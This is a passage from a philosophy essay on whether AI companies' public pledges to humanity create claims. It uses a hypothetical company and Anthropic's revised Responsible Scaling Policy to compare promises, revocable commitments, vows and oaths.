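An institution could change this. The United Nations General Assembly can already pass a resolution calling on Larkfield to pay, but it consists of governments, and nobody has authorised it to accept or refuse money on behalf of humanity. If countries set up a body by treaty to receive and distribute the proceeds of AI, Larkfield could make a promise to that body, which could then demand payment, negotiate over the date and accept an apology. But the promisee would then probably be the new body, with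 humanity as the beneficiary.

### A share of no particular size

On the individual reading, each person holds a claim, but it is unclear what the claim is to. Larkfield didn't pledge money, equal shares or a date, so we can't say that each person is owed, for example, $125 from $1 trillion split among eight billion people. It could offer free AI tutoring, pay for malaria research or cut its prices. A retired woman in Norway might gain nothing from the first two and very little from the third. It seems odd to say that she has a claim if nobody can say what would satisfy it.

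A vague promise can still bind. If a farmer promises a neighbour some of his apples for helping with the pruning, without saying how many, he breaks his promise if he gives her none, and probably if he gives her only one. Larkfield could give everyone one cent for about $80 million, and no ordinary reader would call that sharing the benefits. No exact amount separates a token from a share, but Larkfield shared nothing, so it failed the Norwegian woman on any reasonable interpretation of what it owed her.

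It is harder to say what she could demand before the company has plainly failed. Raz argues that no right has a closed list of corresponding duties, because a right can create new duties as circumstances change. He thinks, for example, that the right to take part in politics now requires governments to publish their plans before deciding on them, because modern states have become so complicated. Similarly, a claim to an unspecified share could require Larkfield to work out a scheme, publish it, and include everyone in it. The Norwegian woman would have a claim to be included before she had a claim to any particular amount. If Larkfield then settled on $125 in cash, she would have a claim to that amount.

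This answer works only if the company is bound to include her. As with the duty to give to the poor, no one has a claim if the giver may choose the recipients, but leaving only the amount open just makes the claim vague. Anthropic has left the recipients of its fund open, so no individual could claim part of it. Altman and Pachocki's goal for OpenAI offers every individual on Earth an opportunity to have a "meaningful share" but leaves the amount open. If OpenAI had promised this rather than describing it as a goal, its wording would be the better basis for individual claims.

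The word "opportunity" weakens the pledge in another way. Hart describes two people who both see a ten-dollar bill in the road, with no sign of who owns it. Each is free to pick it up, but neither has a duty to let the other have it. A company that only makes its AI available to all might leave people in a similar position. They could complain if it shut them out, but not if they lacked the electricity, education or money to use the AI.

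The missing date matters less than it seems, because a promise to benefit a particular person has to be kept while she is alive, or at least in some way she would have cared about, such as a payment to her children. If a company had instead promised humanity as a body that it would share its wealth "eventually", it might be able to say for centuries that the time has not yet come. Tens of millions of people die every year, so if Larkfield has the money and waits fifty years, it will have broken its promise to most of the adults it addressed, even if it is generous to everyone who is left.

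### Releasing a company from a promise to billions

If Larkfield owes each person a separate share, each person can waive hers without affecting anyone else's. The declaration leaves open what would happen to a waived share. If Larkfield could keep it, the company would have a reason to collect waivers, perhaps by putting one in its products' terms of service. Few people read such terms, and someone who clicks "agree" without knowing that she has a share can hardly have chosen to give it up.

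A pledge to stop work, like OpenAI's commitment on concentrated power, can't be divided into shares. Suppose Larkfield had also pledged to halt the development of any AI system it couldn't reliably control. Some years later, it is building a system it only partly understands, which scientists think could find a treatment for a new and deadly disease. Nearly everybody wants the company to continue, but one man tells it to stop, as it said it would.

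A smaller case shows the effect of his refusal. Ana promises Ben and his sister, who share a flat, that she won't bring her dog when she visits. Ben later tells her he doesn't mind the dog, but his sister still does. If Ana brings it, she wrongs his sister but not Ben, because each of them can waive only their own claim. Larkfield is in the same position with billions of people. Everyone who agrees to its continuing gives up their own complaint, but the man who objects keeps his.

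Full release from the pledge therefore requires everyone's consent, which is impossible to get in practice. Infants can't consent, and neither can people who have never heard of the pledge. Even if everyone could reply, the last few could demand a large payment for agreeing.

The man's veto can prevent Larkfield from being released, but it doesn't follow that Larkfield must stop. On Raz's account, a right justifies a duty only if no weightier considerations count against it, and Scanlon similarly excuses promisors in emergencies. If the disease is bad enough and the risk is small enough, Larkfield may be justified in carrying on without the man's consent. It would still owe him an explanation, and perhaps compensation if something went wrong. But Larkfield would be deciding for itself whether there was an emergency, and it stands to profit from deciding that there was.

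A majority vote would take that decision out of the company's hands. But a billion voters can no more waive somebody else's claim than Ben's neighbours can vote away his lift. The minority might also include the people with the most to lose, such as those who live near a laboratory where the system would test its treatments. Larkfield could have avoided this problem by pledging to halt unless a majority of the world's adults voted otherwise. A vote to continue would then wrong no one, because nobody would have been promised more. Larkfield can't add that condition later without the agreement of the people it has already made the promise to.

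A majority vote fits the collective reading better, since groups often decide things that way. But humanity has never adopted majority rule, and the result could depend on whether people or countries voted. Small countries outnumber large ones, so most governments could approve a release that most people opposed.

Governments might instead act as representatives, each deciding for its own citizens. Raz says that the rights of guardians and trustees reflect the interests of the people they act for, so a government should waive its citizens' claims only for the citizens' sake. A government that expected large tax revenues from Larkfield's new system would be a poor judge of whether a waiver served its citizens. Representatives seem better suited to making demands than to granting releases, because a government can withdraw a mistaken demand but may be unable to undo a mistaken release once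 the company has acted on it.

People who can't waive a claim at all appear to have none on Hart's theory, because nobody controls the corresponding duty. On Raz's general theory, a person can have a right even if she can't cancel the duty. He thinks a right to education, for example, requires others to provide each individual with educational opportunities whether or not that individual wants them. But he also holds that promisees can always waive their claims, which suggests that a claim nobody could ever waive would have to rest on something other than a promise.

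The word "ever" matters because the infant will be able to waive her claim when she is older, and until then her parents may be able to waive it for her. The person who never hears of the pledge lacks only information. If somebody told him about it, he could waive his claim as easily as the reassured hearer could. If he has no claim, it must be for one of the other reasons we have considered, such as the view that a promise has to be heard. Humanity as a body is different because nobody could be told of the pledge and waive the claim on its behalf.

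### Promisees who do not exist yet

About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for a century and the pledge included them all, Larkfield's trillion dollars would have to cover some 21 billion people, and an equal share would fall from $125 to about $48. Without a cut-off date, there is no equal share to calculate. Larkfield could instead invest the money and pay out only the returns. At 4% a year after inflation, these would come to $5 a year for each of eight billion people, for as long as the fund lasted. The words "all of humanity" don't settle whether Larkfield should give living people $125 each now or pay $5 a year so that later generations also benefit.

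The unborn person can't have a claim today if only existing people can have claims. This may not matter much, because she will have interests when she is born, and Larkfield can already make it impossible to give her anything. If we think she will have a claim on the company in thirty years, we can criticise Larkfield now for spending the whole fortune, much as we can criticise a man for hiding broken glass in a playground that no child will use until next year.

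A technology that changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children also changes who is born. Suppose Larkfield breaks its pledge, and the unborn person's parents meet only because of the layoffs and migration that follow. If Larkfield had kept its word, she would never have existed, so she can't say that the breach made her worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It is a serious difficulty for complaints about harm, but a less serious one for complaints about broken promises. Ana can wrong Ben by not driving him even if he enjoys the walk and meets his future wife on the way. If the unborn person has a promissory claim, she can complain that Larkfield didn't give her what it owed her, without having to show that she would have been better off if it had.

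Future people make it even harder to release Larkfield from its pledge. Suppose everyone alive agreed to let the company continue with its dangerous system. About 350,000 babies would be born the next day. If the pledge covers each person from birth, each baby would be a new promisee who had not agreed to the release, unless Larkfield could also stop making the promise to newcomers.

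## Pledges that their makers can change

Larkfield could never get a release from billions of people, but it could have avoided needing one by adding "We may revise this commitment" to its declaration. Many public pledges come with such a right, stated or understood. OpenAI, for instance, wrote new principles in 2026 that omit some of its 2018 commitments. But if Larkfield is free to drop its pledge whenever it likes, it may seem to owe the reassured hearer nothing even while the pledge stands.

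### Two keys to one lock

Molina's argument suggests that Larkfield could still owe the hearer something, although Molina writes about couples, political parties and contracts, not company pledges. Only the promisee can release someone from a promise, but Molina argues that people can also take on obligations that either side can end. Until one of them does, the person who took on the obligation owes the other something. Molina calls these obligations "commitments", but companies use that word for almost anything, so we can call them revocable commitments.

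Molina's main example is a couple, Paula and John, who agree not to sleep with anyone else. While the agreement lasts, John can demand that Paula keep to it and blame her if she doesn't, and only he can forgive her. But Paula can end her obligation by telling John that she is ending it. If she sleeps with someone on Friday and tells John on Saturday that the agreement is over, she has breached her obligation to him, even though she could have ended it on Thursday.

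Liberto treats such agreements as promises and objects to them because a promise would give John authority over Paula's sex life. Molina replies that couples don't normally give each other this authority. Molina also thinks it would be wrong to say that Paula made an ordinary promise and that her change of heart simply gives John a very strong reason to release her. Paula isn't asking John for anything when she ends the agreement, and she is free even if he refuses. Even if she promised to be faithful only while they were together, she could still release herself, because she can end the relationship just by saying so.

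Owens explained promises by our interest in having authority over what other people do. Molina adds an "allegiance interest", an interest in binding ourselves to others while keeping control of the matter. Party members have this interest too. A new member might pledge not to plot with the party's opponents, and she can end that obligation by resigning. But resigning doesn't cancel the membership fee she already owes, which only the party can waive. So a person can end some of her obligations herself but not others, even when she took them all on together.

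Making a pledge revocable doesn't increase the number of people who have claims. Molina requires uptake and thinks both sides must agree to the arrangement, so the result for the six people would be much the same as on Owens's view. If the reassured hearer did have a claim, it would be weaker than a promisee's. Molina suggests that courts enforce sales and leases but not fidelity agreements because only sales and leases give one side authority over the other. If so, the hearer could complain of a breach but would have little basis for suing.

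### Whether an obligation can be optional

Many philosophers would say that Paula has no obligation. Thomas Hobbes wrote that "where Liberty ceaseth, there beginneth Obligation", and Bernard Williams thought that once a person is under a moral obligation, "there is no escaping it". If Paula can end her obligation whenever she likes, she seems to have been free all along.

But she isn't free to be unfaithful and say nothing, since a private change of mind doesn't release her. Similarly, an employee who can resign at any time still owes her employer a day's work until she resigns. Molina also thinks we should look at what an obligation is for before deciding whether the person who has it can control it. The duty not to injure people would be useless if attackers could cancel it, but part of the value of fidelity lies in the couple keeping to it freely. Molina thinks someone who still refuses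 to call this an obligation is mostly disagreeing about a word.

This reply works well for Paula but applies awkwardly to AI companies. People want a safety pledge to protect them when a company is tempted to take risks, and they don't value that protection more because the company could withdraw it. In this respect the pledge is more like the duty not to injure than like fidelity, so the allegiance interest gives us little reason to let a company have the power to withdraw its pledge.

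A better reason is that nobody knows in advance which safeguards will work. A company that has to follow an outdated list may protect people less well than one that can improve it. This supports a right to change the safeguards but gives much less support to a right to stop protecting people.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic has reserved the right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its own models, since the first version. Anthropic (2023) described the policy as a "public commitment" to a framework that would "evolve over time". The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company wrote that following this scheme implied that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability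 to comply with the safety procedures. A footnote added that it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's language models to be dangerous just because other companies' were.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included its central idea, "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels.

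Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Many of its strictest safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that are "not hard commitments".

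Anthropic retained two narrower commitments to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race against less careful rivals.

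Anthropic amended the policy at least four more times by July. In April, it explained that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and that this had already been true under version 3.0. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its commitments don't cover. This is more reassuring than silence, but a company can be free to pause without owing it to anyone to do so.

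### The dispute over the change

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

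*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy requires regular public risk reports in which the company must say whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers.

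Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest change to a commitment it would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

People disagree about whether the old policy was a promise, and those who think it wasn't can point to its exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, the company said that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections,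 and that it would then also press the US government to act. So for more than a year before the change, the commitment to pause depended partly on what competitors did.

Critics reply that Anthropic didn't present it this way. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Some outsiders also report private assurances. One says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Others say people made career decisions because of the commitment. They say everyone expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but few expected it to give up the commitment to pause.

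Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, sees it differently. He says he always expected the policy to change fundamentally, as new projects often do, and that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. But he also wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

Some critics objected, much as Hobbes did, that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that changing the policy was far from easy, because he had been pushing for the revision since February 2025. But the difficulty of changing a policy inside a company doesn't give anyone outside it a say. John couldn't stop Paula from leaving him even if she had to fill in forms for a year first.

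### Whether announcing a change is enough

If the old policy was a revocable commitment to members of the public who had taken it up, then on Molina's view Anthropic could end its obligation to them by telling them it was doing so. Publishing the new policy where it had published the old one is arguably enough, since Anthropic could hardly write to every reader.

Announcing a change to a pledge can't undo an earlier breach, however. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed its latest safety evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It said that the delay had improved the evaluations and posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months. If it owed the public those evaluations by the original deadline, it still breached that obligation, despite the extension. The lapse was tiny, but the same reasoning would apply to a company that trained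 a dangerous model first and changed its policy afterwards.

Anthropic does not appear to have done that with the commitment to pause. Two weeks before version 3.0, it judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, though confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If that judgement was right, Anthropic changed the policy before it had to meet any further requirements tied to that threshold.

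Critics may think this makes the timing worse, because a safety commitment matters most when it is about to become burdensome. Molina's account partly allows for this complaint. If Paula ends the agreement without a good enough reason, her obligation still ends, but she may wrong John by giving his interests too little weight. John can then resent what she did and demand an explanation, though Molina doesn't think she owes him an apology.

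Whether Anthropic's explanation is good enough depends on whether a pause by one company would really make the world less safe. Williams and Freund agree that there is a collective action problem, but argue that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation of every developer. If it could have done so and didn't, people exposed to the risks might reasonably complain that it gave up the commitment too easily.

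This assumes that Anthropic had the power to release itself from its old policy. If the policy was an ordinary promise, the announcement was only a warning that the company no longer intended to keep it. The warning would still help anyone who had relied on the promise, and the earlier it came the better. But it wouldn't release the company, just as Ana can't free herself from a promise to Ben by calling him the night before to say she has changed her mind.

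The right to revise also leaves the public with very little protection. Anthropic undertook to publish any new version of the policy "prior to or on its effective date", so it could publish a weaker version and act on it the same day. Paula usually has to have a painful conversation to end a relationship, whereas a company may need only a board decision and a new document on its website to change its pledge. Anthropic did lose trust as a result of its change, but it didn't have to get anyone's agreement first.

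### Private assurances

When an employee tells a particular person to hold the company to its policy, that person hears the assurance and can reply. The assurance therefore avoids most of the problems with uptake that affect a pledge to humanity. If it was a promise, that person has a claim of her own, even if the published policy gave the public none.

It is less clear what such an employee could have promised. A researcher can't normally bind a company to stop training its models, any more than a waiter can promise that the restaurant will never close. She could promise to object or to resign. A chief executive, or an employee sent to speak for the company, could plausibly promise more.

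The wording of an assurance also matters. "You should hold us to this" could mean that Anthropic would not remove the commitment, or only that people should criticise the company if it broke the rules then in force. Someone who understood it the first way could say that the company had given up its power to release itself from the commitment, at least in its dealings with her. On the second reading, she has no complaint of a broken promise if Anthropic changed the rules before doing what the old ones forbade. We would need to know who said what, and in answer to which question, to tell these cases apart. Even without a promise, a person who took a job because of a careless assurance may have a complaint about her loss.

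The British government is easier to identify as a recipient. Anthropic responded to the government's call for such policies in 2023 with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which described the company's commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. The company had reason to expect that officials would consider this when deciding how strictly to regulate AI.

But the response mostly describes a policy that Anthropic says it is "unilaterally adopting", and telling someone about a commitment is different from making it to her. If Ana tells Carl that she has promised Ben a lift, she hasn't promised Carl anything. The officials have a somewhat stronger claim than Carl to have been promised something, since Anthropic was trying to show them that it would behave responsibly. Any promise it made them would be to the British government, not the public.

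### How much a right to amend covers

Anthropic disclosed from the start that it could revise the policy. The first version includes a process for updating it, and when Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it said that the board would have to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body the company set up. These provisions don't exempt the commitment to pause, so on a literal reading, the board could remove it through the same process it would use for a minor correction.

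We usually read a right to change a promise as leaving its main point in place, unless the promisor says otherwise. Suppose Ana tells Ben, "I promise to drive you on Friday, but the time may change." She can move the lift from six to seven, but she can't use those words to cancel it.

The reason Anthropic gave in 2023 for planning to update its policy favours this narrower reading. It expected to define safeguards for more powerful models and to make "course corrections" as it learned more. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the company might replace a safeguard or move a threshold, but would still pause if it couldn't meet its own standard. The footnote about other companies' models would have strengthened that impression, although it concerned how to measure risk, not when to amend the policy.

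Someone who first read the policy in 2025 had less reason to draw this conclusion, because by then Anthropic had said that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. But Version 3.0 removed the general commitment before Anthropic had said that this was happening, and the exception didn't obviously include a right to remove the commitment in case it happened later.

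Theorists of promising disagree about whose understanding matters. For Owens, a promisor gives up only the authority it intends to give up, so if Anthropic's board always intended to keep full control, the public only ever had a revocable claim. For Shiffrin, it can be enough that people would reasonably take the company to be binding itself. On that view, the narrower reading has more force, especially for the earliest readers. Scanlon would ask what Anthropic deliberately led people to expect, which could differ between the public and those who received private assurances.

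Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by saying which terms they may change, for what reasons and with whose agreement. Anthropic does some of this for its Roadmap, where it says it will "strive to avoid" weakening goals simply because it can't achieve them. In April 2026 it also gave the Trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers, but it still only has to consult the Trust about changes to the policy itself. If the company needed an independent body's agreement to weaken a safeguard, it could no longer end the obligation alone.

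Larkfield could partly limit its power to change the pledge without involving anybody else. It could keep the right to withdraw but promise to give a year's notice, and give up any right to shorten that year. It would still owe the notice if it decided to withdraw, like the party member who can resign but still owes her fee. Anyone with a claim under the pledge could then insist on a year to find other protection.

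## Vows, oaths and obligations owed to no one

A pledge that its maker can withdraw is still owed to somebody, who can insist that it be kept until it ends. But perhaps Larkfield's pledge is owed to no one. The company would then have an undirected obligation to share its wealth, which it took on by giving its word. People seem to take on obligations like this when they swear oaths and make vows.

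### Who receives an oath

Fruh (2019), in *Promising's Neglected Siblings*, argues that oaths and vows belong to the same family as promises. All three can create moral obligations, whereas announcing a firm intention does not. As Liberman explains in *On the Rationality of Vow-Making*, Fruh thinks an oath differs from an ordinary promise because it isn't made to anyone.

The main example is the Hippocratic Oath, which doctors swear when they enter the profession. Liberman considers three possible promisees and rejects them all. The doctor can't be making a promise to her patients, because she doesn't have any yet. Her future patients can't accept the oath, and it binds her whether or not they agree to it. The medical profession can't accept a promise either, unless we define acceptance very loosely.

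These arguments are weaker if a promise doesn't need acceptance, or if acceptance can come late. A professional body also has officers and rules, so it could accept a promise much more easily than humanity could. But none of the three can release the doctor, which is another reason to doubt that any of them is the promisee. A patient can let her doctor discuss her case with a journalist, but she can't free him from his oath. Nor could a medical association free its members by telling them that they may now harm people.

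Oaths of public office are harder to classify. The judge who administers a new president's oath can't release her from it. Voters can remove her at the next election, but they can't excuse her from upholding the constitution until then. The state is a better candidate for the promisee, since it has officials who can accept a promise on its behalf. Liberman thinks oaths of public office are plausibly also promises to another party.

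Leib (2024), in *Contract as Vow or Oath*, objects that legal theorists have been too quick to assume that vows and oaths give nobody a claim. Rulers in ancient China swore oaths to seal alliances, and their allies presumably had claims to enforce them. Under the Song dynasty, friends who became "blood brothers" vowed that any of them who grew rich would share his wealth with the others. Larkfield's pledge was similar, but the brothers swore to one another, while Larkfield swore alone to people it had never met. Leib's examples show that an oath can have a promisee, which is consistent with Fruh's view because that view requires only that some oaths have none.

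### The breadth test

Fruh proposes a "breadth criterion", under which a theory of promising should also cover oaths and vows. Fruh thinks Scanlon's theory has trouble meeting it. Scanlon's Principle F applies only if somebody expects performance and wants assurance of it, and there may be no such person when an oath has no counterparty.

Fruh suggests that a theory based on normative powers would do better, but that depends on which theory. Owens and Shiffrin both say that a promisor transfers something to the promisee, but an oath without a promisee has nobody to receive it. To pass the test, a theory has to let people create a duty for themselves without giving anyone authority over it.

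Scanlon could reject the test, since obligations that look alike may have different sources. He would then need a separate explanation of oaths, and we would have to ask which explanation fits Larkfield's pledge.

### Vows as resolutions without excuses

Liberman's explanation of vows starts with private commitments. A resolution is firmer than an ordinary intention. Someone who has resolved not to drink for a month should turn down an excellent wine, though she may accept champagne if refusing it would deeply offend her host. For Liberman, a vow is a resolution that allows no excuses except accident and impossibility.

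Binding yourself with a vow seems irrational when your circumstances or values may change. Liberman answers that a rational vow lasts only as long as the person keeps a certain role or identity. Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, had vowed to uphold the law, and she broke that vow in 2015 by refusing to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples. She could have kept it by issuing the licences, or escaped it by resigning, since it bound her only while she was clerk.

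Larkfield might escape its vow too easily. If the vow lasts only while Larkfield is an AI company, Larkfield could sell its AI business and keep the fortune. Liberman also describes Dana, who vows to give away 70% of her income for as long as she identifies as an effective altruist. If Larkfield's vow similarly depends on its values, a new board could escape the vow by sincerely adopting different ones.

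Liberman limits such escapes in two ways. Giving up a role is sometimes wrong, and plausibly so when someone has already collected its rewards. People also can't redescribe every breach as a change of role. A husband who vowed to support his wife but fails to defend her cooking to his parents can't claim to have entered a new kind of marriage that exempts cooking. Similarly, Larkfield can't claim to have become a company that shares everything except its profits.

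Liberman thinks breaking a private vow is irrational rather than immoral. If Alma promises her friend Bart that she won't leave graduate school before her exams, she wrongs him by quitting. If she only vowed it to herself, others may think her foolish or weak-willed, but she has wronged nobody. That verdict would be far too mild for Larkfield, which announced its commitment to the whole world.

### Holding people to the resolutions they express

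Liberman's *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* explains what the public announcement adds. The theory combines three claims:

- Promising to do something expresses a resolution to do it, on condition that the promisee accepts.
- Resolving to do something on that condition commits a person to doing it, unless she has a good excuse.
- Anyone who publicly expresses a state of mind has to act as that state requires, even if she isn't really in it.

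The third claim is meant to apply to more than promises. A student caught using his phone in class may apologise only to protect his grade, but he still has to put the phone away because his apology expressed regret. Similarly, Larkfield's directors couldn't excuse themselves by saying they had never really resolved to share anything.

Liberman then has to explain how a resolution can produce a duty to someone else. Suppose you tell your elderly neighbour that you have resolved to mow his lawn, and his landscaper overhears. You now owe it to both of them either to mow the lawn or to warn them that you won't. But suppose you say that you will mow it only if your neighbour keeps agreeing to the plan, and he does. You have given him control of the plan. If you then change your mind, he can resent it even if you warned him, while the landscaper can't complain as long as you warned her.

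Larkfield's declaration is more like the announcement they both heard. The company didn't say its plan depended on anyone's agreement, so on Liberman's theory it may owe its readers only one of two things, to share or to warn them in time that it won't. If it had written "We will share our wealth with everyone who accepts this offer", those who accepted would have a better case for a claim.

Liberman doesn't think this clause is enough to turn a resolution into a promise. Someone might resolve to lift weights five times a week if her trainer agrees to work with her, without promising the trainer anything. Liberman replies that both sides must also understand that one is making a promise and the other is accepting it. That seems right, but it weakens a theory meant to explain promises in terms of resolutions, because the parties must already have the idea of a promise.

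### Whether the pledge is more like an oath or a promise

The older model of a vow did have a promisee. Aquinas held that a vow is a promise to God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that saying a vow aloud and having others witness it could confirm it, but that neither was essential. The people who heard it were therefore witnesses rather than promisees. If a vow is not made to God, either it has no promisee or someone else must be the promisee.

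Larkfield's wording leaves it unclear whether it is promising its readers anything. It describes humanity in the third person and never says "you". Oaths are often worded this way. A president swears to defend the constitution, and doesn't usually tell the voters that she promises them anything. But Leib quotes Raz's observation that law or custom determines the duties people undertake in an oath, and Larkfield chose its own terms, as promisors do.

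The audience makes the pledge look more like a promise. A few witnesses are enough for an oath, but Larkfield published its declaration in every major language, as if it wanted each reader to feel included. People often swear oaths in public too, though, so this is not decisive. Leib suggests they do so as if to show that others may hold them to account. But a crowd can hold an official to account even if no one in it has a claim of her own.

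The pledge's purpose is closer to that of an oath than that of a promise. Officials swear oaths because they are about to have power over many people who can't each bargain with them, and Larkfield is in a similar position. A promise more often gives a particular person something they can use, as when Ben plans his evening around the lift he was promised. Few of Larkfield's readers could use its pledge in this way. However, unlike Larkfield, which gave itself its role, an official enters an office that other people have defined and can usually remove her from.

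The pledge is probably more like an oath of office than like Ana's promise to Ben, but it could be both an oath and a promise. Liberman notes that the words "I do" can express a vow and a promise at once. Larkfield might likewise have made a promise to the reassured hearer and sworn an oath to share with everyone. The oath would cover the infant and the person who never hears of it as fully as it covers the reassured hearer, because an oath doesn't need uptake from the people it benefits.

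### Wronging everyone who keeps promises

Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion even about ordinary promises. Conventionalists think that promises depend on a social practice. Hardly anyone denies that the details do, and even Shiffrin, who opposes conventionalism, agrees that convention settles which words and gestures create a commitment. The disputed claim is that people have to keep their promises because of what they owe to the practice or its members. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promising* (1998) mentions two versions of this claim, one based on the practice's social benefits and the other on fairness.

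John Rawls defended the version based on fairness, which holds that anyone who voluntarily takes the benefits of a just institution has to do her part under its rules. Someone who breaks a promise has used the practice of promising without doing her part. Ronquist, in the draft paper *‘Trust me’*, points out that this obligation seems to be owed either to nobody or to everyone who keeps promises. If it is owed to everyone who keeps promises, Ana may not wrong Ben by leaving him at home, since he might be a notorious promise-breaker. Some conventionalists accept something like this. Ronquist cites Liam Murphy's view that it is a mistake to think a broken promise primarily wrongs the promisee.

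This result gives complaints to the wrong people for the wrong reason, though it seems less strange for a pledge to humanity, because Larkfield addressed everyone. The refuser would have a complaint if he keeps his own promises, even though he turned the pledge down, while the infant would have none. People who keep their promises would also have the same complaint if Larkfield had broken its word to a single supplier. They could say that the company had exploited a practice they uphold, but not that it had withheld something it owed them.

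Ronquist argues that conventionalists can give a better account by looking more closely at who contributes to a promise. Promisors usually benefit from being trusted, and only the promisee can give them that trust. In doing so, the promisee risks being let down. When a close friend promises to come to your birthday party, you believe her because of what you know about her, not because of how honest strangers are. If fairness requires people to do their part for those whose efforts they benefit from, your friend owes it to you in particular to come.

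This argument works best for friends, and Larkfield is a stranger to nearly all its readers. If they trust it, this may be partly because other companies have kept their word. Ronquist allows that a promise to a stranger might also be owed to everyone who has helped create general trust, so Larkfield's more honest rivals might have a complaint. But she doubts this, because general trust may be only a background condition. A health service depends on roads, but we don't usually count the people who built the roads as contributors to it.

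The disbeliever doesn't trust Larkfield. Ronquist imagines Unfortunate Una, who makes a promise without gaining trust or anything else from it. If Una breaks her promise, she doesn't necessarily wrong the promisee, though she might still have an undirected obligation to follow the rules of promising. So on Ronquist's argument, the reassured hearer can have a claim, but the disbeliever probably doesn't.

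Ronquist also thinks that a power to promise can't exist just because it would be useful. In a society where nobody had heard of selling a promise to a third party, people couldn't make promises that could be sold, because no one would understand them. Pledges to humanity may face a similar problem. People understand the words, but they have no settled rules about who may accept such a pledge, insist on it or release someone from it.

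### What changes if nobody has a claim

Suppose Larkfield's declaration was an oath owed to no one. The company still has to include the disbeliever when it shares its wealth, because it swore to do so. But if it doesn't, everyone is in Carl's position rather than Ben's. They can urge Larkfield to keep its oath, but they can't demand a share as their due or forgive the company for withholding it.

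Whether people have claims also affects what repair the company owes. The directors might repent after losing nearly all the money, with $10 billion left. If each of eight billion people had a claim, the company would owe each of them $1.25 towards what it should have paid, unless they agreed to something else. If nobody had a claim, it would owe repair to no one. It should presumably still do something close to what it swore, but it could spend the money on a vaccine without asking anybody.

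An oath is stricter than a promise in one respect, because there is no promisee to grant release. Even a unanimous vote of humanity would not free Larkfield. Religious communities have faced this problem, and Leib describes how the rabbis developed ways to annul vows that people regretted. No one has the role of annulling companies' vows, though the law sometimes empowers an official to enforce duties to the public.

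Even if no one had a claim against Larkfield, anyone, including the refuser, could still criticise it for breaking its word. Liberman describes a doctor on a plane who ignores a sick passenger because she doesn't want to miss any of her film. The passenger has a special complaint against her, but everyone else on board can blame her too.

The company's leaders would also have reasons of integrity. Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, argues that making a resolution gives a person an additional reason to carry it out, much as making a promise does. *Honour, Oaths, and the Rule of Law* (2019) describes oaths and honour as personal motives that can keep judges and other officials to their duties. Honour here means the desire to be well thought of and to deserve it. The directors who approved the declaration may have a sense of honour, though the company itself has none. Their successors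 didn't swear anything, so they may feel less bound. Governments deal with this by having each new official take the oath, and Larkfield could ask the same of each new director.

Finally, Larkfield would have reason to keep its word in order to be trustworthy. A regulator deciding whether to believe its safety assurances should consider whether it kept its pledge. But the company will care less about being believed if it becomes so powerful that it no longer needs anyone's trust, which is also when the public would most need it to keep the pledge.

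### Whether an undirected duty is easier to escape

A duty owed to no one is not necessarily easy to outweigh, though critics may worry that it is. Liberman imagines a passenger on a delayed flight who promises a stranger to write a bad review of the airline. That obligation is directed but very weak. A duty not to wipe out a species would be much stronger, even if it were owed to no one.

Whether a duty is owed to someone matters after something outweighs it. A promisor who breaks her word in an emergency can still owe the promisee an explanation or compensation. If nobody had a claim against Larkfield, it would owe nothing further under its pledge, so it would have less reason to make sure the emergency was real.

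Larkfield might also argue that it could do more good by spending the money differently, for example on a new laboratory that its directors calculate would help people twice as much as sharing the proceeds. This would be a strong argument if the company had only a general duty to do good. But it swore specifically to share its benefits, and an oath would mean little if the person who swore it could drop it whenever she found a better project.

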